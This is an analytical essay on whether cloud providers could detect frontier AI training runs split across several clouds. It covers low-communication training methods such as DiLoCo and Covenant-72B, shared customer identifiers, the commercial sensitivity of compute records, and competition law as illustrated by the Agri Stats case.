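In ordinary data-parallel training, the copies of a model exchange corrections after every step. Kryś and colleagues use an example to show why nobody does this over the internet. If a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60, the chips compute only 6.25% of the time. If the copies exchange once every 500 steps, or after about 33 minutes of computing, the chips compute over 97% of the time.

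Simply synchronising less often used to spoil the model, because the copies drifted apart. DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and others introduced in 2023, largely solved this. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the method as follows. M copies start from the same parameters, θ_old, and each trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text. Copy m ends up with parameters θ_m. The system then averages how far the copies have moved:

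Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

The method treats this average as if it were the correction from a single large step, and passes it to a second updating rule that also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. All copies continue from the result. Using this second rule works much better than just averaging the copies' parameters. Since the copies exchange data once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H.

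Seferis and Fist knew of DiLoCo but still expected that providers could detect a split run from its traffic. They argued that even after a thousandfold reduction, a frontier run would produce very large amounts of traffic at regular intervals that a provider could recognise. They also pointed out that researchers had tried DiLoCo only on small models, of up to about a billion parameters.

Larger runs have followed. For INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the start-up Prime Intellect connected up to 14 groups of eight H100s over the internet. The groups trained for 38 minutes at a time and then took about 8 minutes to synchronise. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes at a time and synchronised in 70 seconds. Each participant sent only the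 largest 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, in a 2-bit format, and carried the remainder over to the next round. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. A full update would be 288 GB at 32 bits per parameter, so each participant sent about 2 GB per round.

Training this way did not make Covenant-72B obviously worse. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Llama 2 is also an old model, from 2023. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the Californian threshold.

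Douillard and colleagues at Google have compared the two ways of training more directly. In their method, Decoupled DiLoCo, the copies no longer wait for each other, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They found that models trained this way did about as well as conventionally trained ones at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Their results for millions of chips come from simulated hardware failures, while the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The arrangement matches the four-provider example, except that one company ran all four sites.

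To see how such methods would fare against D, suppose the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, in a million updates. Nobody has trained a model anywhere near this size over such links, so the table only shows how much traffic the published methods would produce if they worked at that scale.

| How the four sites synchronise | Data each site sends in 90 days |
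|---|---|
| After every update, at 32 bits per parameter | 4,000,000 TB |
| Every 24 updates, at 4 bits per parameter (a version of Decoupled DiLoCo) | 21,000 TB |
| Every 500 updates, at 32 bits per parameter (DiLoCo) | 8,000 TB |
| Every 30 updates, compressed 146 times (Covenant-72B) | 900 TB |

Seferis and Fist set D by taking the 4,000,000 TB in the first row and lowering it by "few orders of magnitude". If that means three, D is 4,000 TB, which would catch the two DiLoCo versions but miss traffic like Covenant-72B's. If it means four, D is 400 TB, which would catch all of them. So the algorithm can still work against the methods published so far, but only if D is lowered by more than the factor of a thousand they considered.

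A lower D also catches more lawful traffic. A customer who backed up the same trillion-parameter model with a second provider once a day would send 4 TB a day, or 360 TB in 90 days. The provider might tell backups from split runs by direction, since a backup goes one way, while copies that synchronise also receive data. That would not help with honest developers who train one model across several data centres.

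The argument from regular intervals has weakened too. INTELLECT-1's traffic came in a burst after every 38 minutes of training, which a provider would easily notice. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site sends a small fragment of the model at every step while training continues. Douillard and colleagues do this to avoid overloading the network, but it also replaces the bursts with a steady stream. Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably also disguise the pattern. Rahman (2026) judges in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that monitoring internet traffic is likely to be ineffective against a determined and capable developer.

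Seferis and Fist say their method would fail outright if the parts of a run could train almost independently, with next to no data passing between them until the developer combined them at the end. They note that nobody has tested such training at the frontier. If it worked, they say, regulators might need chips that can attest to what they have run. They cite an estimate that building this capability into AI hardware would take two to four years.

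### The shared customer identifier

The algorithm may not need D as much as its design suggests. If all providers used the same identifier for a customer, a central body could add up all the compute that customer rented, whether or not the jobs exchanged data. Few companies would exceed 10^26 FLOP across all providers, and most of those would be well-known AI developers who should be reporting large runs anyway. The body could ask the others what they used the compute for. Traffic records would then help to check their answers, and inconclusive records would matter less.

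That makes the identifier the most important part of the scheme, and the algorithm receives it as an input. In the fourth assumption, Seferis and Fist call sharing records "easy" because providers already collect the information and there are only a few of them. They see the political obstacle as getting the United States, the EU and China to agree on an international body and a standard procedure. They suggest that providers might exchange the information voluntarily until then.

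Heim and colleagues found that providers already pass some customer information to other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. But Microsoft cannot identify a developer from the developer's Amazon account number, so the two providers would have to derive a common identifier from something they both know, such as a company's registration number. Even that would not match a parent company with its subsidiary unless both providers traced them to the same owner.

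Heim and colleagues list linking cloud accounts to real people and companies as future work, and give split runs as one reason. They warn that a well-resourced customer may actively hide its identity, and that AI tools could make it easier to forge business documents. But very few customers need frontier-scale hardware, so providers could investigate each of them thoroughly. Banks do this with their riskiest clients, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a company. Providers would have many more customers to investigate if they included everyone above R.

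Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' legal names with identifiers to protect privacy. This would do little to hide the largest customers. A provider that saw an anonymous entry for 11,500 H100s over 90 days could probably guess whose it was, since there are few candidates. Cryptographic methods for matching customers might prevent this, but the algorithm doesn't use any.

A shared identifier also helps only if a single customer is behind the run. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, joining and leaving as they liked. If each had rented its chips from a cloud provider, an algorithm that adds up each customer's jobs would have found 70 small customers and no large run. Covenant-72B was far below all the thresholds, so this is not yet a practical problem for regulators.

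A missing identifier limits the rate test even for a run by a single developer. All four providers in the example would flag their customer, but an inspector at any one of them would find what looked like a model too small for California's law to cover. To learn that the model was four times as large, the inspector would have to know what name the customer used at each of the other three providers, and then ask them about it.

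## OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of several competing clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several clouds at once and announce their suppliers. In 2026, Anthropic also disclosed many of the sums in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. But outsiders can't see what the two developers do with the machines from month to month. The clouds would have to share this information with each other to add up the computing used in a split run, and the largest clouds also build their own AI models.

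### Who rents from whom

From 2019, OpenAI relied on Microsoft as its only cloud provider. By early 2025 this no longer gave it enough chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 that February because it had "run out of GPUs". According to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract several months later. OpenAI now also has deals with Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

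Anthropic's three main suppliers are Google, Amazon and Microsoft. All three also own shares in it and sell models that compete with its own.

| Developer | Cloud | Spending commitment | Cloud's investment in the developer | Cloud's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | About $10.0 billion in 2026, up to $20 billion more | Gemini |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | About $5.0 billion in 2026, up to $15 billion more | Nova |
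| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion, agreed in 2025 | Phi |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Owns 27% | Phi |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, agreed in 2025 | $50 billion in 2026 | Nova |

Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes Google's and Amazon's share purchases, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports Microsoft's investment. The Information reported OpenAI's commitments and Microsoft's stake. The $50 billion figure for Amazon comes from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

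Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion that run into 2029. SpaceX builds the Grok models, and said in its S-1 (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two SpaceX sites where Anthropic rents capacity.

These contracts supply far more compute than the legal thresholds. TechInformed reported that Amazon plans to supply OpenAI with "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Even 200,000 chips no faster than H100s would perform about 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation, five times the Californian threshold, and Amazon is only one of OpenAI's suppliers. This computing rate is also about 65 times the limit that Seferis and Fist's figures imply, so their test would flag OpenAI at Amazon for as long as the contract lasted, regardless of what the chips were used for.

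### Why several suppliers are weak evidence of evasion

Both developers have ordinary reasons to spread their work across clouds. A single supplier may run out of chips, as OpenAI discovered. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it deliberately diversified. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips and clouds. This keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one company, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

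A developer who splits a training run across clouds must rent from several, but many honest developers also use several. Suppose 1% of frontier developers were hiding such a run and 80% of the honest ones used several clouds. Learning that a developer used several would raise the probability of a hidden run from 1% to about 1.25%. These percentages are invented, but the increase will be similarly small whenever most honest developers use several clouds.

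A single training run that crossed from one company's machines to another's would be more unusual. The announcements cover where the developers rent capacity, not which jobs they run on it, so they don't establish that anyone trains a frontier model this way. A developer could still have an innocent reason to do so, such as a contract that ended halfway through a run.

A detector therefore needs a list of declared runs to compare with the providers' records. Suppose a developer declares the earlier example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, split equally among four providers, and names the providers and the dates. Each provider can check that its counters show about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training in that period. If all four counts match the declaration, no provider has to show its records of the run to a competitor. The providers need to pool only their records of compute that no declaration covers.

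This works well for a company that has declared nothing, because all its compute is then unexplained, but less well for a very large developer. Suppose a developer uses 10^27 FLOP in 90 days (about 383,000 H100s at 34% utilisation) and says that most of it went on answering users' questions. An undeclared run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would be 12% of the total, and an estimate from invoices is far too rough to reveal it. The providers would have to classify the developer's jobs one by one and compare the training they found with what the developer had declared.

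### What the clouds already see

Cloud providers already know a good deal about the AI developers they supply. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

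At least one cloud provider had access to its partner's customer numbers and viewed its revenue trends weekly. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance information, which one of the five companies described as "very sensitive". The cloud providers also gained non-public insight into what their partners would need next. One of them called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure. This insight helps a cloud provider decide where to build data centres and what to put in them.

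The clouds got some of the information from running their platforms. All three let customers use other developers' models alongside the cloud's own, so the clouds can see which models are popular. At least one tracked how often customers chose its own models over other companies' and used the figures in business decisions. A cloud can do this with any developer that sells through its platform, including those it hasn't invested in.

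FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and much of what they wrote concerns what the clouds could do with the information. The documents also end in September 2024. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration. But the conflict of interest has grown since 2024, when Amazon had invested in Anthropic and not in OpenAI. Amazon now supplies and part-owns both.

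Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs that "could inform their competitive strategies". Companies use such filings to list anything that might go wrong, so this is evidence of what worries Anthropic, not of what any supplier has done. Anthropic has also begun arranging its own data centres so that it depends less on its competitors.

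Each cloud provider sees only what customers do on its own machines. Microsoft accounts for about 16% of the total of Anthropic's three minimum commitments. This is only a rough guide to how much of Anthropic's computing Microsoft sees, because the contracts run for different periods. Microsoft probably sees far more of OpenAI's computing. Cape Fear Advisors examined $34 billion of OpenAI's costs in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and close to half went to Microsoft. If cloud providers shared their records with each other, Microsoft would also learn about the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic do on other clouds.

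### What each field would tell a rival

A shared record might have six fields:

| Field | Use in finding a split run | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Connects the parts of a run | Who the provider's largest customers are |
| Chip type | Gives the peak speed | How easily the customer could move to another cloud |
| Number of chips | Gives the size of the job | How large the next model is, and how much of the provider's stock is taken |
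| Dates | Show which jobs overlap or follow each other | When training ends and when the contract comes up for renewal |
| Utilisation | Turns chip-hours into FLOP | Whether the customer is short of chips or paying for idle ones |
| Price | None | How low a competing bid has to be |

The dates and the number of chips could reveal an upcoming launch. If 38,000 chips ran steadily from January to March and the customer rented many more in April, a rival might conclude that pre-training had finished and that the customer was preparing to serve a new model. A cloud provider with its own models could then move up a launch of its own or cut its prices before the customer's model came out.

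The rival could also estimate the size of the model. Llama 3.1 used about 38.5 training tokens per parameter. If the new model used the same ratio, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes C ≈ 231 × N², and a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model with about 660 billion parameters, trained on about 25 trillion tokens. The real ratio might be quite different, but the rival could still make a fair guess at what the customer will have to charge, because the cost of answering a question rises with the number of active parameters.

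Utilisation shows how much spare capacity a developer has. Before the GPT-4.5 launch, a rival who saw that OpenAI's chips were almost fully used, with no new ones on order, could have predicted the shortage and gone after its customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a developer who books too little capacity may lose customers to competitors, while one who books too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Low utilisation would reveal that a developer had booked too much, which a supplier could use in the next negotiation.

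The chip type matters because Amazon and Google each design chips that customers can rent only from them. FTC staff found that switching to another type can require costly software rewrites. If Google saw a record showing that a developer trained entirely on Amazon's chips, it would learn that the developer would be hard to win over. If half the developer's jobs already ran on Nvidia chips, almost any cloud could make it an offer.

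Prices are the most obviously sensitive field for bidding. Google advertises discounts of around 56% over three years on some GPUs, but large customers negotiate privately, and some of the discounts that clouds gave their AI partners were much larger than certain advertised ones. A provider that knew a rival's price could undercut it slightly instead of making its best offer. A detector doesn't need prices, since they aren't used to calculate FLOP.

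A detector also doesn't need all the other fields separately. Each provider could do the multiplication itself and share only a customer's monthly total in FLOP, which would hide the chip type and utilisation. But the algorithm would still need the customer, the timing and the amount of compute. The total would jump when a large run began and drop when it ended, so a rival who could read the record could follow the developer's training schedule. Cryptographic methods try to avoid this by comparing records without revealing them.

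Some of the fields are already public for the largest customers. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have initial periods that end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Competing clouds can use these dates to plan offers. But the contract terms don't show how many chips Anthropic is currently using or what for.

### What contracts and data-protection law allow

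Cloud contracts protect a customer's code, data and models most strictly, with exceptions for maintenance and legal requirements. Providers have more freedom with records about the account, such as how many chips a customer rents. Heim and colleagues write that providers collect these records for purposes that include billing, marketing, improving services and meeting legal duties. Providers also already share some information for fraud and credit checks. None of these purposes clearly covers telling a competitor how much compute a named customer uses.

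The exception for legal requirements is the most useful one for detection. If a law required providers to report large jobs to a regulator, a confidentiality clause would be unlikely to stop them. Laws on child sexual abuse material similarly require cloud companies to report what they detect. The voluntary exchange that Seferis and Fist suggest as an interim measure could not rely on this exception. Providers would probably need each customer's consent, perhaps as a term of the contract, and a developer intent on evasion would have a strong reason to refuse.

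Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the provider seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. If a court counted disclosing records without permission as such a breach, Amazon could lose a customer that owes it at least $110 billion.

Data-protection law covers only part of the record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, not companies. A company's rental of 11,500 H100s from March to May is not personal data, but its employees' names, email addresses and IP addresses are, and so are its owners' identity documents.

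The GDPR complicates the shared customer identifier, because matching a subsidiary with its parent company may mean comparing details of the people who own them. It allows this only with a lawful ground, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and it limits the data to what the purpose needs. Sending the data outside the EU brings further conditions. Providers could leave employees' details out of the record, but owners' details would be harder to omit.

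Much of the remaining secrecy is a commercial choice that providers could reverse at any time. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) note in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* that providers often withhold their network layout and free capacity even from their own customers, who could use the information to run their jobs more efficiently. Providers do this to stay competitive or to keep the freedom to change their systems.

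Cloud providers can also disclose a named customer's terms if they have a strong enough reason. In its S-1, SpaceX identified Anthropic as a customer and published the price of their first agreements, $1.25 billion a month, along with the end date and notice period, presumably because securities law requires companies to tell investors about important contracts. A reporting law for training runs could override commercial reluctance in the same way. Without one, competition law would still restrict what rivals may tell each other, even if customers waived their contractual rights and the clouds were willing to share the information.

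## Agri Stats and the competition rules on data exchange between rivals

Competition law lets rivals exchange some kinds of information but forbids others, even if the rivals have not agreed on prices. No court appears to have ruled on whether rivals may pool compute records, so cloud providers have to reason from cases in other industries. The most detailed recent case concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana data company that collected figures from nearly all the large American chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports about each other. The US Department of Justice and six states sued the company in 2023, and it settled in May 2026.

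### How information alone can weaken competition

Suppose two clouds each rent out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour, and each chip costs $2 an hour to run. Each cloud makes a profit of $10,000 an hour. If one cuts its price to $2.80 and rents out 15,000 chips, its profit rises to $12,000 an hour. Once its rival notices and matches the new price, the first cloud goes back to renting out 10,000 chips and makes only $8,000. The cut therefore pays only if the rival takes more than half the contract period to respond. If the clouds can read each other's records, the rival responds at once, so neither has a reason to cut its price and customers keep paying $3 without any agreement between the clouds.

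The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) calls the visibility of rivals' decisions "market observability". Data on output and costs can increase it, as price data can, because a company that knows how much its rivals can produce can better predict what they will charge. Observability also helps companies that collude, since each can check whether the others are keeping to the deal.

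The department considers an exchange riskier if the data is recent, if it is broken down by company, customer or product, and if the recipients trust it, for instance because a third party has audited it. A data pool for finding split training runs would need all of these features. The department also objects when only sellers see the data, because they then know more than the buyer in every negotiation.

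### American and European law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to fix prices is illegal whatever its effects, but courts judge an agreement to exchange information under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the exchange substantially harmed competition. The defendant can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved them too.

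A plaintiff can show harm by proving that prices actually rose, or by proving that the companies have market power and offering some evidence that the exchange hurts competition, as the governments suing Agri Stats argued in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. In a private suit over pork, the Department of Justice (2024) had already told the court that an exchange can violate section 1 without any price-fixing. The government has rarely sued on that theory, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

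The benefits have to be benefits to competition, which is a problem for a scheme whose purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider public safety as a reason to restrict competition. On this view, cloud providers could not defend pooling data just by saying that undeclared training runs are dangerous.

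Cloud providers might find better support in a much older case, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Building contractors had been ordering the full amount of cement for one job from each of several makers, at a fixed price. If the market price rose, they took delivery from every maker and got far more cement at the lower price than the job needed. The makers exchanged details of these contracts to catch the contractors, and the Supreme Court held that sellers may share information to prevent fraud on themselves.

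Compute structuring looks similar to the cement contractors' scheme, since each supplier sees only an ordinary order. But the contractors were cheating the cement makers, while a developer who hides a run from regulators still pays every cloud provider in full. Providers could narrow that difference by contractually requiring customers to declare large runs, because a false declaration would deceive the provider as well. It is unclear whether a court would accept the comparison.

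In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by object or by effect. If a restriction is by object, the authority doesn't have to prove that it harmed anyone. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list exchanges of pricing intentions and of current and future production capacity among those that can fall into this category.

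The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its *Banco BPN* judgment of July 2024 that an exchange of information between rivals can be a restriction by object on its own. Portugal's competition authority had found that 14 banks shared lending data for more than ten years, including planned changes to loan margins and each bank's lending in the previous month. The Court held that an exchange is unlawful by object if the information is confidential and strategic. Information is strategic if, alone or combined with what a rival already knows, it makes the rival less uncertain about what a company will do next.

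The banks disclosed their own pricing plans, whereas a cloud's records mostly describe its customers' activity. But a rival could combine a large customer's chip count with published contract dates to predict when the cloud will have free capacity. A European authority might therefore rule against an open pool without showing that any price had risen. The providers could still claim an exemption if the exchange made the market more efficient, gave consumers a fair share of the gain, went no further than necessary and left enough competition.

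### What Agri Stats collected and what it sent back

Meat processors gave Agri Stats direct downloads from their accounting systems. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the downloads covered everything from hatching rates and feed costs to wages, and listed the buyer, product, amount and price for every sale. Agri Stats audited the figures and converted them to common measures so that processors could compare them.

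Agri Stats had a "give-to-get" policy, under which a processor had to supply complete data for all its plants to receive the reports. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office and the other plaintiffs told the court that Agri Stats' subscribers accounted for over 95% of US production of broilers (chickens raised for meat) between 2007 and 2021. For turkey the figure was over 80%.

The weekly sales reports contained the previous week's prices. One line quoted in the complaint covers marinated chicken drumsticks in jumbo trays. It showed the processor its own average price, the industry's average and the average for the most expensive quarter of sales. It also showed that the processor's price was the seventh-highest of the eight sellers, and how much revenue it was losing by charging less than the others. A processor in seventh place knew that it could raise its price with little risk, since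 nearly every other seller already charged more.

Agri Stats published average prices, not each rival's own, but some categories had only two sellers. Averaging does little to protect anyone in that case. Suppose a processor sold 600,000 pounds at $2.00 and the report gave a market of 1,000,000 pounds at an average of $2.08:

- Total sales: 1,000,000 × $2.08 = $2,080,000
- The rival's sales: $2,080,000 − (600,000 × $2.00) = $880,000
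- The rival's price: $880,000 ÷ 400,000 pounds = $2.20

Other reports gave figures for each plant under a code number, along with a list of the companies and plants taking part. They included how many breeder chicks (the future parents of broilers) each company had placed. Breeders begin to lay about six months after placement, so these figures showed who was planning to expand. In 2009, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors that his company had no reason to increase production because Agri Stats data showed that nobody else was going to.

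Supermarkets and restaurants wanted the reports, but Agri Stats refused to sell to them. An employee told one restaurant group that it would not be "a good situation for us" if a buyer could quote Agri Stats figures in a negotiation with Tyson, a subscriber.

### The evidence that prices rose

Tyson began using the weekly reports in January 2010 to find chicken products it sold below the national average price. By May 2012, it had raised the average price of its supermarket trays by more than 20%. The plaintiffs argued that costs and supply did not explain the increase. Executives at Tyson and at the pork processor Smithfield testified that they knew of no case where their companies had used the sales reports to cut a price.

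The plaintiffs' economist, Marc Rysman, tested whether this was a general pattern. In a competitive market, high prices should fall towards the average about as often as low prices rise towards it. Rysman found that when Agri Stats had marked a price as low, chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise it as they were to cut a price marked as high.

Rysman also looked at what happened when the reports stopped. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. The Department of Justice says he found that, after allowing for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by over 20% when the reports began and fell by about 8.6% when they ended.

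These effects are large, but the estimates come from one side's expert, and "up to" gives only the top of a range. The pandemic also disrupted meat markets a few months after the pork and turkey reports stopped, which must have made their effect harder to isolate. Agri Stats' president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

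Judges have disagreed about the reports. In February 2026, Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota refused to dismiss the government's case before trial because "numerous fact issues remain", as MLex reported in *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). In July, Judge Sunil Harjani in Illinois rejected a similar claim by private buyers against five turkey processors. He found no evidence that the processors had used the reports as the buyers described, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026). He allowed a trial on a separate claim that three of the processors had agreed to cut supply.

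Part of the disagreement is about anonymity. Harjani had seen only scattered attempts by turkey processors to identify the company behind a figure. In a private suit over pork, Tunheim had seen evidence that processors tried this and succeeded about 60% of the time. Compute records under the anonymous identifiers that Seferis and Fist propose would probably be even easier to trace.

### The settlement

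The parties settled shortly before trial, so no court has decided whether Agri Stats broke the law, and the company admitted nothing. Under the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the company must stop producing sales reports. Apart from a few exceptions such as anonymous feed recipes, it may publish only totals and averages, not figures for a single company or plant. It also can't tell processors who took part or how they rank.

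The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if it reflects a decision about production. A figure that covers at least half of a meat's sales must include data from three or more processors, with none supplying over 70% of it. Agri Stats must also sell most of its remaining reports to anyone who wants them, including supermarkets. A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for up to seven years, and the judgment lasts ten. The company also agreed to pay the states $350,000, according to the order on the Minnesota Attorney General's website.

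Agri Stats has had to follow these terms since 18 May 2026, while the court considers whether to approve them. The court does not appear to have entered the final judgment yet.

In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, critic Lee Hepner says the settlement still lets Agri Stats receive sensitive data and gives processors an incentive to share more of it publicly. The government wants the reports sold openly so that buyers can use them too. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information*, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the antitrust division, calls it a "significant red flag" when companies share data with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for everyone else.

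Cloud providers could not answer that objection by publishing their compute records, because doing so would reveal developers' plans to every competitor and show a developer who was hiding a run what the providers had noticed.

### Compute records and the former safety zone

For about 30 years, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge surveys of prices or wages among health-care providers if the surveys met certain conditions, except in extraordinary circumstances. Companies in many other industries used the conditions of this published "safety zone" as a guide when planning their own exchanges, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023).

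The Department of Justice withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. The department explained in *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* that it had come to regard the policy as "overly permissive" on information sharing. The policy's conditions are still a useful test, because a pool that fails them would have worried the agencies even under the more lenient approach.

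| | Former safety zone | Agri Stats settlement | Pool for finding split runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A third party | Agri Stats, with a monitor | A third party could |
| Age of the data | Over three months | 45 days on average, or 90 for production decisions | Current, to catch a run in progress |
| Contributors to each figure | At least five | At least three | The clouds that one customer uses, often two to four |
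| Largest contributor's share | 25% | 70% | Often above 25% |
| Detail | Too aggregated to identify anyone's prices or pay | Totals and averages | One identified customer at a time |

The settlement's limits on the age of data, the number of contributors and each contributor's share are looser than the safety zone's. But the safety zone allowed price surveys, while the settlement bars Agri Stats from issuing price reports and requires it to offer most of its other reports for sale to anyone. The settlement binds only Agri Stats, so cloud providers can't treat the settlement's limits as a new safety zone.

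A pool could easily meet the first condition by having an auditor or a public body run it. That alone would not count for much, because Agri Stats was also a third party.

The age limit would delay detection without making it useless. Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 January to 31 March. Under the three-month rule, the cloud providers could pool January's records at the start of May and March's at the start of July, three months after the run ended. Regulators could still penalise the developer for failing to declare the run, but they could not intervene while it was under way. The delay would also protect customers less than it appears to, because large cloud contracts run for several years. The Department of Justice points out that data several months old may still describe the present market if contracts come up for renewal only once or twice a year.

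The minimum of five contributors and the 25% limit on each one's share are harder to meet, because a customer's total can include only the clouds that customer uses. If fewer than four clouds contribute, at least one must supply more than 25%. The run split equally among four providers would just meet the share limit but would be one contributor short.

Anthropic's published commitments give a rough idea of a real case. Of the minimum sums it owes its three main suppliers, 44% goes to Google, 40% to Amazon and 16% to Microsoft. If SpaceX's agreements are added at their maximum value, the shares are 31% for Google, 30% for SpaceX, 28% for Amazon and 11% for Microsoft. There would then be only four contributors, and three of them would be over the limit. The clouds could instead publish one combined total for all customers, which the rules might allow, but nobody could use it to detect a split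 run.

The condition on detail conflicts with the purpose of a pool, because the agencies wanted figures that could not be traced to a particular company, while a detector has to trace them to a particular customer. Publishing only the customer's total, and not each cloud's share, would not help much. If two clouds serve the customer, each can subtract its own share from the total to learn the other's, just as a meat processor could work out a rival's price from the average of the rival's price and its own.

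The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the Justice Department doesn't consider data exchanges legal just because the data is aggregated. Compute records would probably meet the department's definition of sensitive data. Wilson Sonsini reports that in a 2022 settlement with meat processors, the department defined such data as non-public information relevant to "at least one dimension of competition".

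A pool could still be legal. An exchange outside the safety zone was never automatically unlawful. The agencies weighed its likely harm against its benefits, as a court would now.

The harm to competition depends mainly on what information cloud providers get back. According to the government, Agri Stats did harm by sending each processor its rivals' data. If cloud providers send their records to a regulator and receive nothing in return, they learn nothing new about each other. But even a warning that a customer has exceeded the threshold across several providers would reveal that the customer has other suppliers and is training something large.

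The settlement contains a partial model for handling such data. Agri Stats may still collect prices for one profit analysis, but the settlement bars its account managers from seeing them and requires that the data not identify the buyer. A detection pool could similarly separate its staff from the clouds' sales teams, but its data would have to identify the buyer.

### Refusing a flagged customer

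If cloud providers stop renting chips to a developer that their pool has flagged, they face a separate legal risk, even if they exchanged the records lawfully. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, but if competitors agree to refuse one, a court may treat the agreement as a group boycott. Some group boycotts are illegal per se, like price-fixing.

Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that copying was wrongful and they were only protecting themselves. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that even if copying was unlawful, companies could not band together to police it. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a developer for breaking California's reporting law would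 be in much the same position.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court narrowed the per se rule, explaining that it had generally applied where companies with a dominant position cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete, without a plausible argument that this made the market more efficient. A joint refusal to supply frontier compute closely fits that description, because few companies can supply it and the largest of them compete with the developers they supply. The refusal would remove a rival from the market for months, perhaps because of a false alarm. The developer could sue for three times its losses under the Clayton Act. EU law is also strict about agreements to shut out a competitor.

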